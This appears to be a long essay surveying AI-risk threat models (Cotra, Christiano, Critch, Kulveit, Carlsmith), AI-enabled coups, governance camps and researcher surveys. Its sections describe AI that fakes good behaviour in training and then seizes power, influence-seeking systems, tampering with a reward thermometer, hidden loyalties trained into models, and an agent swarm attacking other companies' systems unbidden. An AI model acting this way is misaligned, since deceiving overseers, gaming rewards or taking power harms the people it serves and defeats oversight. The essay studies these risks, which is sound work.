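The scenarios about influence and easily measured goals come from Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Respondents could also give weight to "other scenarios". The list doesn't name gradual disempowerment or AI-enabled coups, which researchers have since written about at length. Gradual disempowerment is closest to the scenario about easily measured goals, and a coup would probably have counted as misuse.

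### Takeover by one AI or by many

*Threat Model Literature Review* (Kenton et al., 2022), from DeepMind, compares ten accounts of how misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe. One of the most detailed is by Ajeya Cotra, who imagines a company that races to build the most capable model it can and takes only obvious precautions. The company uses human feedback to train a model called Alex on many kinds of task. Alex learns to plan towards long-term goals, and it comes to understand that it is being trained and what its evaluators like to see. Whatever its goals are, Alex can now best achieve them by looking safe. The company then sets many copies of Alex to work on research and development. Once humans can no longer correct them, the copies can achieve their goals better by seizing power than by behaving well.

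Cotra doubts that better feedback or more varied training would prevent this, because a model that understands its evaluators can probably satisfy stricter ones too. She sees more hope in supervising how a model reaches its answers and in inspecting its internals to select for the right motives. Kenton and colleagues point out that a company could also deploy the copies in stages, which would give people time to notice trouble.

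Joseph Carlsmith splits the argument into six claims that must all be true, from "building such systems will become feasible" to "losing power permanently would be an existential catastrophe". Multiplying their probabilities gave him a 5% risk by 2070, which he would raise by a couple of points because some dangers don't fit the six claims. He gave feasibility a 65% probability, so anyone who now considers it settled would start from about 8%, the product of the other five. He counts the combined power that all misaligned systems gain, so his estimate isn't limited to a single AI.

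In part 2 of his essay, Christiano describes a takeover with no single culprit. Developers try an enormous number of possible AI behaviors and keep the ones that score well. An AI that seeks influence scores well, because pleasing its trainers is a good way to get influence. Society comes to depend on many such systems, and some of them fail early, as when an automated corporation steals its investors' money. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster leaves people too weak to recover if many systems fail together. At that point the systems have more to gain from controlling the aftermath than from continuing to behave well, and each failure sets off others.

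Developers could try to stop this chain during training, but if they favour systems that seem nice, they also reward influence-seekers for seeming nice. Anyone hunting for influence-seekers has to be able to outthink them, and if AIs do the hunting, they may be influence-seekers too. The remaining option is to reduce society's dependence on AI. Kenton and colleagues ask why governments wouldn't simply require human decision-makers in the military. Christiano thinks that reducing the dependence might be very expensive, and that people may not see the need in time. If they are good at fixing small failures, they may never get a medium-sized one as a warning.

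### Losing control without a takeover

The catastrophe described in Part 1 of the essay could happen without a power-seeking AI. Trial and error can show you which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether you have helped him work out if he should. Christiano expects machine learning to make us much better at the first kind of task than at the second. Police forces, for example, might reduce complaints and make the public feel safer, at first by preventing crime and eventually by hiding their failures and intimidating people who complain.

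For a while people can notice this and choose better measures. But as society gets more complicated, they need AI to help them choose, and that AI is also pursuing something measurable. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really will be getting richer. The best time to intervene is therefore early, while humans can still judge whether a measure is good. Kenton and colleagues doubt that people would fail if no AI were working against them, since they could gradually improve the measures and use AI to reason better.

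Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a similar loss of control driven by competition. Companies adopt software that does their managers' jobs, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with each other, too fast for banks or regulators to follow. They sell people wonderful goods very cheaply, so nobody can show a court that they are doing harm. By the time people realise that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies eventually use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

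Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that keep up by automating themselves. The ending is the same, because competition drives the process regardless of who takes each step. He compares the process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so it may be easier to talk the whole group out of going than just one person. Fixing or shutting down one company's AI might likewise achieve little. Critch thinks it is arguably necessary both to intervene on individual companies' AI and to reduce the competitive pressure.

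*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to culture and the state. Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to keep them running. A government that depends on workers for taxes and on citizens for soldiers has to keep them reasonably content, but one that taxes data centres and commands drones doesn't. AI could weaken both kinds of influence by replacing human labour and thinking. The losses also reinforce each other, because economic power shapes politics and culture, which shape the economy. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be an effectively irreversible loss of human influence.

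*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that before human workers compete with AI alone, they will have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If these teams are more efficient even though the assistants distort what they produce, important work could drift away from human values while humans are still nominally doing it.

People delegate decisions all the time and can usually take them back, so handing decisions to AI isn't a catastrophe in itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it, though they might still be numerous and rich. This suggests that one way to intervene is to keep each step reversible, for example by making sure some people still know how to do the work.

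Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual AI systems isn't enough. They propose measuring how much influence people are losing, limiting AI's influence, strengthening human influence, and learning how to align whole institutions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a version of gradual loss of control in which people lose their jobs to AI and can't afford to live. Like Kulveit and colleagues, it places much of the remedy outside the technology itself, in how society adopts AI and provides for people's needs.

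Other gradual accounts end in a sudden collapse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts Kulveit and colleagues' slow drift with the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account, in which AI erodes political and economic systems until they are much more likely to break down. Stronger institutions and emergency reserves might help a society survive a sudden shock, but they would help less against a slow drift that never produces an emergency.

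### People using AI against people

In the war and misuse scenarios, somebody has to decide to do harm. Developers can restrict who gets dangerous abilities, governments can prepare defences, and rival states can negotiate before a crisis. Making an AI more obedient helps only if the person it obeys can be trusted.

Dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse to cooperate. *AI-enabled coups*, the summary of a longer report, describes how AI could remove this obstacle to a coup. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with systems loyal to one person. The head of an AI company could secretly train systems to serve him, then have them build the same loyalty into later systems, including ones the army uses. A few people could also keep the best AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, hack the army's robots or plan the coup. They might not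 need to control most of the army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

Successful alignment could make such a coup easier, because the plotters need AI that obeys them. To help prevent one, companies could check their models for hidden loyalties, monitor what the models do, stop insiders from tampering with training, and tell outsiders how capable their systems are. Most of these measures would also help against a takeover by AI.

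One reader suggested never training a "helpful-only" model, which obeys without ethical limits, and someone replied that this was plausible. But another reader worried that an AI with fixed values of its own might resist correction if those values turned out to be terrible. Refusing a would-be dictator and accepting correction from humans are both good habits for an AI, but it isn't obvious how to train either habit without weakening the other.

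### Technical cause and path to catastrophe

Kenton and colleagues leave deliberate misuse aside and sort the ten accounts of misaligned AI by what goes wrong in training and how this leads to catastrophe. One possible cause is specification gaming, where training rewards the wrong thing. In an account by Michael Cohen and colleagues, an AI rewarded for keeping a room at a certain temperature learns that its reward depends on the thermometer reading, and tampers with the thermometer. The other cause is goal misgeneralisation, where the rewards are fine but the AI learns a goal that matches them only in training.

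A catastrophe can happen because misaligned AI seeks power, or because many systems we depend on interact in ways we can't stop.

| Technical cause | Misaligned AI seeks power | Many systems interact |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Cohen and colleagues | Critch; Christiano, part 1 |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Soares; Hubinger | None |
| Both | Carlsmith; Christiano, part 2; Cotra; Ngo; Rohin Shah | None |

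Eight of the ten accounts involve AI that seeks power. This count reflects what people had written about by 2022, but it is weak evidence of what is likely because the accounts are not independent of each other. Part 2 of Christiano's essay describes many AIs acting without a common plan, but it is in the same cell as Cotra's takeover because the classification depends more on the AIs' motives than on their number.

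A researcher could use the rows to decide what to fix in training and the columns to decide what else society has to prepare for. But the right-hand column is hard to fit into this scheme, because Critch's process is supposed to work with many kinds of AI. Correcting the training rewards would stop it only if competition didn't push companies back towards the same behaviour.

### As pessimistic as MIRI, for another reason

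Critch, who worked at MIRI in 2015 and 2016, put the chance that humanity won't survive the development of AI at about 85% in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024). He estimated a 35% chance that humanity loses control of one of the first human-level systems, and a further 50% chance that it survives that stage but gradually cedes the Earth to AI. He expected most of the risk from gradual loss of control to fall between 2030 and 2040.

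Critch gives humanity a 65% chance of surviving the first danger, but the gradual process then kills everyone in 50 of those 65 points, or 77%. If researchers solved alignment completely and removed the first danger, his total would only fall from 85% to 77%, assuming the worlds this saved were no better at handling the gradual process than the others. For someone who had put all 85% on misaligned AI, the total would fall to about zero. The two people start with the same P(doom) and may agree about how hard alignment is, but they disagree about how much solving it would help.

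The most serious objection, which Kenton and colleagues report from commenters on the 2021 story, is that such failures would no longer threaten our existence if each AI were aligned with the people it served. Company directors need oxygen too, and an AI aligned with them could warn them of the danger years ahead and help them negotiate limits with other companies.

Critch replied that the central problem was a failure to cooperate on alignment, and that people would need to solve both alignment and cooperation. A warning doesn't help a company that will go bankrupt if it acts alone. Krueger, in *Big Picture AI Safety*, compares this to climate change, where 40 or 50 years of scientific agreement haven't led to effective global action. But nobody has had aligned superhuman negotiators for climate change. If such negotiators could write and enforce agreements that people can't, the objection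 would be much stronger.

By 2024 Critch had added a different reason. He expects 1–10% of people to accept an economy that no longer serves humans, some because they care only about their own goals and others because they think machines deserve to replace us. He guessed from conversations with hundreds of colleagues that 1–10% of AI developers would be fine with human extinction. Such people could grow powerful using AI that obeys them perfectly, which answers the objection about alignment. But the story now depends on what some people want as well as on competition.

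The catastrophe people expect also affects the remedy they choose. Critch wants to protect industries that serve people and not machines, such as healthcare, farming and education, so that powerful businesses have a reason to keep humans alive. He co-founded a healthcare company partly for this purpose.

The difference also exists among optimists such as Belrose, who told the same interviewer that she saw about a 1% chance of an AI takeover and a 5% chance that extreme inequality of wealth and power would become permanent. She supports open-source AI because it would let more people share in the gains.

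### One catastrophe can lead to another

These threat models overlap somewhat. Clarke and colleagues had to exclude cases of the superintelligence and influence-seeking scenarios from the one about easily measured goals, and Clarke later acknowledged the overlap. Christiano says the world of part 1 could quickly turn into that of part 2, with no sharp boundary between an AI that pursues a bad measure and one that has stopped pursuing the measure at all. He also says that if takeoff is fast enough, he expects something closer to the classic single takeover, with the same problems arising inside one laboratory. His choice of threat model therefore depends partly on his view of takeoff.

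A gradual loss of control can also end in the use of force. Carl Shulman, commenting on Christiano's essay, complained that its wording led readers to imagine a future without robot armies. He argued that AI systems in conflict with humanity would surely control whatever armies mattered. Another commenter, Wei Dai, described AI-run companies merging until one AI controls a whole country's economy and then turns on humanity. Krueger expects the causes to be structural, but he thinks failures of global coordination will eventually produce "basically an out-of-control replicator", which he says the conventional picture of superintelligence describes reasonably well.

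Coups blur the line between human and AI takeover. A plotter who can't rely on other people has to trust AI systems with enormous power, and they might keep him as a figurehead only until they no longer need him. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) finds the existing discussion of loss of control "both diverse and divided". It groups the gradual process that Kulveit and colleagues describe with Adam Bales's account of how AI might disempower people through a takeover. One mechanism Bales describes is disenfranchisement, where AI plays the key role in deciding humanity's future. Either gradual drift or a takeover could lead to it.

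Since the scenarios overlap, it makes sense to give weight to several of them, as most of Clarke and colleagues' respondents appear to have done. Even Critch assigns 35 of his 85 points to an early loss of control and spends at least one day a week on that problem.

A difference in emphasis still matters if it changes which actions look good. Suppose a human takeover would destroy a tenth of the future's value and an AI takeover would destroy all of it. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that a coup could then be an improvement, because it might end the race that makes an AI takeover likely. If a coup replaced an average future, it would do more good than harm whenever the chance of an AI takeover was above 10%. A reply argued that successful coups would mostly replace good futures, because if the AIs hand power back to the plotter, alignment must have gone fairly well. If the chance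 of an AI takeover in those futures was only 5%, the coup would do twice as much harm as it prevented. One co-author of the report also thinks that rule by one person might be worse than rule by AI, in which case a coup would not be an improvement even if it prevented an AI takeover.

The case for a separate structural-risk camp rests on the belief that aligning each system isn't enough. This belief is a crux for Critch, whose forecast would barely change with good news about alignment. Kulveit and colleagues, including Krueger, share the belief, so Ngo's structural risk cluster does disagree with people who fear only misaligned AI. But a faction needs several shared beliefs, and the evidence for others is weaker. Critch has chosen healthcare, while Krueger has founded a non-profit called Evitable and, according to the podcast For Humanity, sees a crisis of governance and public awareness.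 They may also disagree about takeoff. Critch expects most of the danger to come from a process lasting years, whereas Krueger found it highly plausible that the world could go from roughly normal to superhuman AI running amok in less than a month.

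## Whether to stop, slow or continue: the governance-first camps

People in the governance-first camp think laws, treaties or pauses matter more at present than technical alignment research. They aren't a faction, because a faction needs several shared beliefs, and people from different factions might reach this one conclusion without agreeing on much else. For example, Yudkowsky expects one AI with the wrong goals to kill everyone, while Krueger expects the causes to be structural, but both think technical research won't be enough and governments have to step in.

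### Three routes to the same demand

The most familiar route to a governance-first position starts from the belief that nobody can solve alignment in time. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* (2025) is by a self-described alignment pessimist who spent about three and a half years mostly on research unrelated to today's methods, then turned to international coordination because "there's not enough time left". This person still thinks somebody has to solve alignment, but that it takes rare talent and more years than the race allows.

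Another argument for putting governance first starts from competition between developers. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that now has 1,171 signatures. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. You can accept this argument without thinking alignment is especially hard. Suppose a company could make its next model safe with six more months of work, but a rival would overtake it in three. Each company might be glad to wait if the other did, yet both release early. A rule binding both companies would solve this problem, while more alignment research might not.

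People can also reach a position on whether to stop, slow or continue by asking who should decide. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that AI companies shouldn't police themselves. He thinks new technologies develop in whatever direction makes money unless regulation changes the incentives, and he points out that Anthropic's chief executive was calling for restraint while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf's argument doesn't require a belief in superintelligence. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reports on an open letter that asks for such a regulator and for AI security breaches to be made public. The regulator could be useful whether alignment turns out to be easy or hard.

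We can test whether these people share a crux by asking what news would change their minds. We inferred the answers in the table from their arguments, since nobody has asked them.

| Reason for putting governance first | News that would weaken it | News that would change little |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is too hard to finish in time | A method that reliably aligns much stronger systems | A competent regulator that has no such method to require |
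| Developers are competing | An enforceable agreement that lets everyone take longer | A good method that is too slow or expensive for a company in a race |
| Institutions are weak | A regulator with the staff and power to inspect companies | Voluntary promises from the companies |

Each piece of good news would reassure some of these people but not others, so they look more like a coalition than a faction. Justen gives the American example of the populist Steve Bannon and the progressive senator Elizabeth Warren, who ended up on the same side of an AI bill.

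The case for a faction is stronger if we count only people who want to halt the race to superintelligence. Many of them are hard-alignment pessimists, and aog's scene around MIRI, ControlAI and Pause AI has its own organisations and meeting places. But most of the beliefs this narrower group shares already define the pessimists.

### Tegmark's two camps

Tegmark proposed a map based on what people want done. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (October 2025), he wrote that people in AI safety had increasingly split into two camps. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think superintelligence is inevitable, because of capitalism, China or a lack of regulation, so their own company or country should build it first. Camp B says "don't race to superintelligence", because nobody could control it or it would lead to tyranny, disempowerment or extinction.

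Tegmark thought the camps also disagreed about regulation, with Camp A tending to support voluntary commitments and Camp B binding standards like those for medicines, which companies can't sell until independent experts have approved them. Under such standards, companies could still build powerful tools for science and medicine, but they couldn't build superintelligence unless it met them.

Tegmark used two public statements to tell the camps apart. People from both camps, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction from AI. The 2025 statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Tegmark offered it to the chief executives of all the leading American AI companies, and none signed.

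A missing signature is weak evidence that someone belongs to Camp A. A person at one of the top companies told Tegmark he would have signed if he hadn't feared for his career. A commenter who works at OpenAI refused because he thought superintelligence had no agreed definition and that a prohibition would probably drive development into secrecy, which he considered terrible for safety. Someone else liked the condition about scientific consensus but didn't want a critical decision to depend on polls or a vote.

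In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz covers a related objection from the policy analyst Dean Ball, who called the statement counterproductive and thought any practical version of it "would not feel nice to sign". Tegmark had deliberately left out the details. He thought legislators could work out definitions once there was political will for a ban, as they had with laws against child pornography. One signer added that a halt needn't begin with a law, since biologists agreed among themselves in 1975 to hold off on some genetic experiments.

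This reply doesn't fully answer Ball. Two people can agree that nobody should build superintelligence yet but disagree about whether to let one government inspect another's data centres. We can't learn how many signers would accept enforcement from a statement that leaves it out.

### Do sides harden when people name them?

Several readers accepted that Tegmark had found a real disagreement but disliked the title. One feared that asking people to pick a side would make the groups more real, when the aim should be to let people hold more complicated views. Another pointed to climate change in the United States, where people came to doubt the science more as the evidence grew, because the question had become tied to identity. This reader thought advocates of caution had good arguments but were a minority, so they would do better in a discussion than in a fight.

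Others defended the division, arguing that the two strategies are incompatible. If racing will kill everyone, they said, it is a mistake to treat racing as one respectable opinion among many. They added that earlier statements had allied people who want to prevent superintelligence with people who are building it, and that the new statement ended this confusion. An opponent answered that two incompatible strategies don't imply two groups. There might just be a lot of confused people who disagree on one policy question and could still change their minds.

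The hardening that critics feared happened in at least one case. A reader who shared the post on the Effective Altruism Forum concluded "with dismay" that most of effective altruism was in Camp A, and no longer identified with the movement, partly for that reason. One case can't show that the map caused the break, and this reader already thought extinction was likely. But the map made it easy to assign a whole movement to one side.

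*Plan 1 and Plan 2* replaces the two camps with two plans. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination and build aligned superintelligence later. Plan 2 is to make the arrival of superintelligence go well even if the race continues. People who think racing will probably end in disaster tend to choose Plan 1, and people who think alignment is easier than a treaty tend to choose Plan 2. Supporters of either plan can still be glad that somebody is working on the other.

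The author also thinks Plan 2 gets far more money than Plan 1, so even people who find Plan 2 more promising may do more good by putting extra effort into Plan 1. Suppose each doubling of a plan's budget helps by the same amount. The value of another dollar is then proportional to the plan's promise divided by its budget. If Plan 2 were five times as promising but had twenty times the money, the next dollar would do four times as much good on Plan 1.

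A commenter objected that the plans do conflict, because someone who isn't trying to stop the race will want whoever is best at alignment to win it. This is true for the head of an AI company, who has to decide whether to train the next model, but much less true for a university researcher, who can study a model's internals and also sign a petition for a treaty. Another reader of Tegmark's post wanted both great efforts at global coordination and more safety work in case those efforts failed, but didn't think a relatively responsible developer should stop unilaterally.

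The author suspects that another group supports Plan 2 for bad reasons. Its members want status and have persuaded themselves that they must build superintelligence first because they will do it most safely. Sincere supporters of Plan 2 spend time with these people and become reluctant to back a halt. The author offers no evidence of how common this is. A commenter on the essay who had talked to a few apparently sincere supporters of Plan 2 said that some people understand the arguments for pessimism but don't find them convincing.

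That person listed beliefs that could lead someone to reject a pause. Some are about AI. Perhaps developers can train models to accept correction, at least up to a useful level of capability, or perhaps a sudden takeoff is unlikely. Others are about governments:

- A long pause might become less stable every year.
- The rules needed for a pause might create a bureaucracy that made sensible AI development harder.
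- World leaders might agree to a pause only after a frightening demonstration, which somebody would first have to build.

Beliefs about governments are the best candidates for cruxes specific to the governance question. Two people could agree exactly about how hard alignment is and how fast takeoff will be, and still disagree about a pause because only one of them trusts governments to run it. Belrose's fear of tyranny is one such belief.

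### Never, or not until it is safe

Camp B includes people who would never build superintelligence and people who would wait until they could build it safely. Stop AI wants a permanent ban, while Pause AI wants a halt until developers can show it is safe to continue. ControlAI has called for measures that would prevent superintelligence for about 20 years. MIRI's leaders also belong with those who would wait, since Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible.

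A supporter of Pause AI argued that the two organisations are allies for now, because both need a moratorium before their disagreement matters. Governments can also lift a ban, so even one meant to be permanent might not last. Another commenter said they knew no one who wanted superintelligence never to exist, which suggests the view is rare on that forum.

The difference could matter sooner for somebody who thinks never building superintelligence would be worse than building it now with some care. Suppose she values waiting and building it safely at 100, building it now at 40 and never building it at 0. She should support a pause only if the chance that it becomes permanent is below 60%. If she instead valued building it now at 10 and never building it at 50, she should support the pause even if it were certain to be permanent. With the first set of values, she would want an agreement with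 a clear way to end it, and might oppose one without. Advocates of a halt may therefore disagree while drafting a treaty, well before anyone asks whether to lift the ban.

### How 2026 blurred the line

Tegmark's map worked best when the AI companies' leaders opposed any slowdown, or at least avoided the subject, but by the end of 2026 many of them had asked for a slowdown.

*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported the July statement, whose signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signers included Amodei, Leike, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

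The signers were still a small share of the companies' staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gives one count from the day of publication: 546 people at Anthropic (9.8% of employees), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google and DeepMind (1.9%). The staff totals come from LinkedIn, so they are rough and probably include many people who don't work on AI research. The counts don't show how many of the others disagreed and how many never considered signing. Mowshowitz notes that senior staff were much more likely to sign.

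Mowshowitz also distinguishes between having the option to slow down and slowing down now. The statement called for the option, so a member of Camp A could sign it as insurance and a member of Camp B as a first step towards a halt. Like the 2023 statement on extinction, it got support from both camps partly because it left out what they disagree about.

Events led some of the signers to take stronger positions. That summer a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that important staff who stayed at the company publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe.

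Days later, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* slowing the rate at which companies improve their models. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside each company with employee-level access, companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits, and governments to seek agreements with authoritarian countries. He said pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress.

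In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because there was nothing useful to do with the time. Models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In 2026, researchers had plenty to study. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to advance alignment. This is an empiricist's reason for slowing down, since it assumes that researchers can learn about later models by experimenting on current ones. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* argues for delay for nearly the opposite reason.

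*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei still calls a halt or general pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that people could not build AI safely, so the belief that they can is, by his own account, a crux.

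Tegmark had associated Camp A with voluntary commitments, but Amodei was asking for binding ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points, but he objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence and that its example encourages others to race.

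Anthropic's own limits are looser than those Amodei wants in law. He recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, but Anthropic will wait 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues with help from reassigned staff. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen the wait, and that even a short one keeps a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor.

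The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had criticised Amodei's September essay as a proposal to slow to 50 km/h when the driver needs to stop. After Amodei's second essay, Häggström (2026) raised the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of runaway self-improvement and extremely capable AI. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would total about 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei hoped for. The real delay would be shorter either way, because a company could keep using its previous model while it waited.

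OpenAI also moved towards limits in November. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki had proposed basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and better models have lower scores. A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

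Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. The two also want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which perplexity doesn't measure. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

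Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. As written, this is close to the 2025 statement, since both make superintelligence conditional on safety. *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* had already argued that Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Amodei had said things very similar to the statement they wouldn't sign.

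The 2025 statement and OpenAI's proposal differ mainly in what happens while evidence of safety is missing. The statement would bar everyone from developing superintelligence in the meantime, while the proposal would let companies continue up to a limit they haven't yet chosen. Altman and Brockman oppose a general halt because they think that smarter AI will speed up science, help treat diseases and strengthen national security, and that competition protects against concentrated power. But *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) also quotes them as arguing that even perfectly aligned AI may be beyond our control if it is vastly beyond our understanding. That would be a reason for limits even if alignment were solved.

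### Whether to leave the companies

By contrast, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped found modern deep learning, wrote in October that Altman and Amodei had given speeches very similar to his at the UN Security Council but hadn't done enough about the danger (Bengio, 2026, *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*). He thinks safety teams aren't slowing the race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of releasing the next model.

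Bengio doubts that regulation will arrive in time, and he rejects the argument that America must reach self-improving AI before China, or one company before another. He thinks none of these countries or companies is prepared to build it safely. As a warning, he cites the United States' 1946 offer to put the atomic bomb under international control, which failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first.

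Yoshua Bengio wants a slowdown, an international regulator and more technical research outside the big companies. He isn't asking researchers to stop building AI altogether, so neither of Tegmark's camps describes him fully. He founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that won't scheme and will follow human safety instructions. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work.

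Bengio admits there are real reasons to stay, since employees have information and resources that outsiders lack. A safety researcher who resigns may also make room for someone who worries less. But a resignation can influence people outside the company. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention after Coxon left, which grew when the chief executives themselves called for a slowdown. Later resignations would probably attract much less attention than his did, unless many employees resigned together.

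## Whether researchers' beliefs bunch together

If alignment researchers form factions, their survey answers on different cruxes should correlate, so that knowing what someone thinks about takeoff helps you guess what they think about alignment or a pause. Researchers should also cluster around a few combinations of answers, with few people in between.

Correlated beliefs and sharp disagreements can each occur without the other. Height and weight correlate, but people don't divide into a tall, heavy group and a short, light one, because most are somewhere in the middle. Alignment researchers might likewise range smoothly from relaxed to very worried, with their views on takeoff, difficulty and policy shifting together. Their answers would correlate, but any line between camps would be arbitrary. Or they might split sharply on every question, with each person's answer to one unrelated to their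 answers to the others. Three yes-or-no questions allow eight combinations of answers, and if all eight were equally common, each question would divide the field in half without producing factions.

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one answer that the other accounts for. Suppose 100 researchers answer two questions, and 50 say yes to each. If the questions are unrelated, about 25 people will give each of the four possible pairs of answers. If 40 say yes to both and 40 say no to both, the correlation is 0.6, and each answer accounts for 36% of the variation in the other.

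Nobody seems to have tested for both patterns in a good sample of alignment researchers, but several surveys and interviews give partial evidence.

### Disagreement about the likeliest catastrophe

Clarke and colleagues sent their 2020 survey about catastrophe scenarios to 135 researchers, mostly at leading safety and governance organisations including MIRI, and 75 replied. The median probabilities were close together, at 10–12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other scenarios", but individual answers varied much more. Of the respondents, 64% gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more.

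For each scenario, Clarke and colleagues calculated the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance between people's answers and the mean answer. It was between 9 and 18 percentage points. To interpret this, they imagined six camps of equal size, each completely certain of a different option. For any one option, a sixth of the respondents would answer 100% and the rest 0%, so the mean would be 1/6, or about 17%. The believers would be 5/6 away from the mean and everyone else 1/6 away, which gives

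mean absolute deviation = (1/6 × 5/6) + (5/6 × 1/6) = 2 × (1/6) × (5/6) ≈ 28 percentage points

The real deviations were about a third to two-thirds of this. Researchers disagreed a lot, but they were far from splitting into six camps that each believed in a single scenario.

The respondents could still have formed milder camps, but people within each camp would have to disagree a good deal too, which makes mild camps hard to tell apart from a general scatter. If each camp gave 60% to its favourite and 8% to each of the others, the deviation would be about 14 points, well within the observed range. But five-sixths of the respondents would then give the same 8% to any particular scenario. In the real survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20% for the superintelligence scenario and covered as much as 31 points for some options.

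Correlations are a more direct test. When a reader asked about them, Clarke posted a table and concluded that there were "only weak correlations between some scenarios". Some negative correlation is expected, because a person who raises the probability of one scenario has to lower the others to keep the total near 100%. With six equally variable answers and a fixed total, the average correlation between pairs of answers must be −1/5, even if nobody belongs to a camp.

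Clarke added that the correlations might have been stronger if respondents had not been told to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. Respondents were also very unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant picking answers at random. Careless or unstable answers push correlations towards zero, so people's beliefs may have bunched together more than the survey could detect.

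The survey covers only one crux, the choice of threat model, so it doesn't show whether people who feared a single superintelligence also expected a sudden takeoff or thought alignment especially hard. It is also old, and views were already changing when it was run, as 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues say they would do many things differently if they ran it again.

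### P(doom) and timelines in 2026

The survey taken before the Summit on Existential Security in February 2026 is more recent and covers more than one crux. It asked attendees for their P(doom), here meaning the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Answers from the 59 attendees who agreed to share them ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The most common answers were between 20% and 29%, but a smaller group answered 50% or above, including nine people at 70% or more.

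Factions would produce a second group, but there are more mundane explanations. People who are very unsure often say 50% because it is a round number. Attendees also interpreted "disempowerment" differently, which could have spread out their answers. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another counted only futures in which few or none of our values survive, which excluded a deliberate handover to AI successors that keep many of those values.

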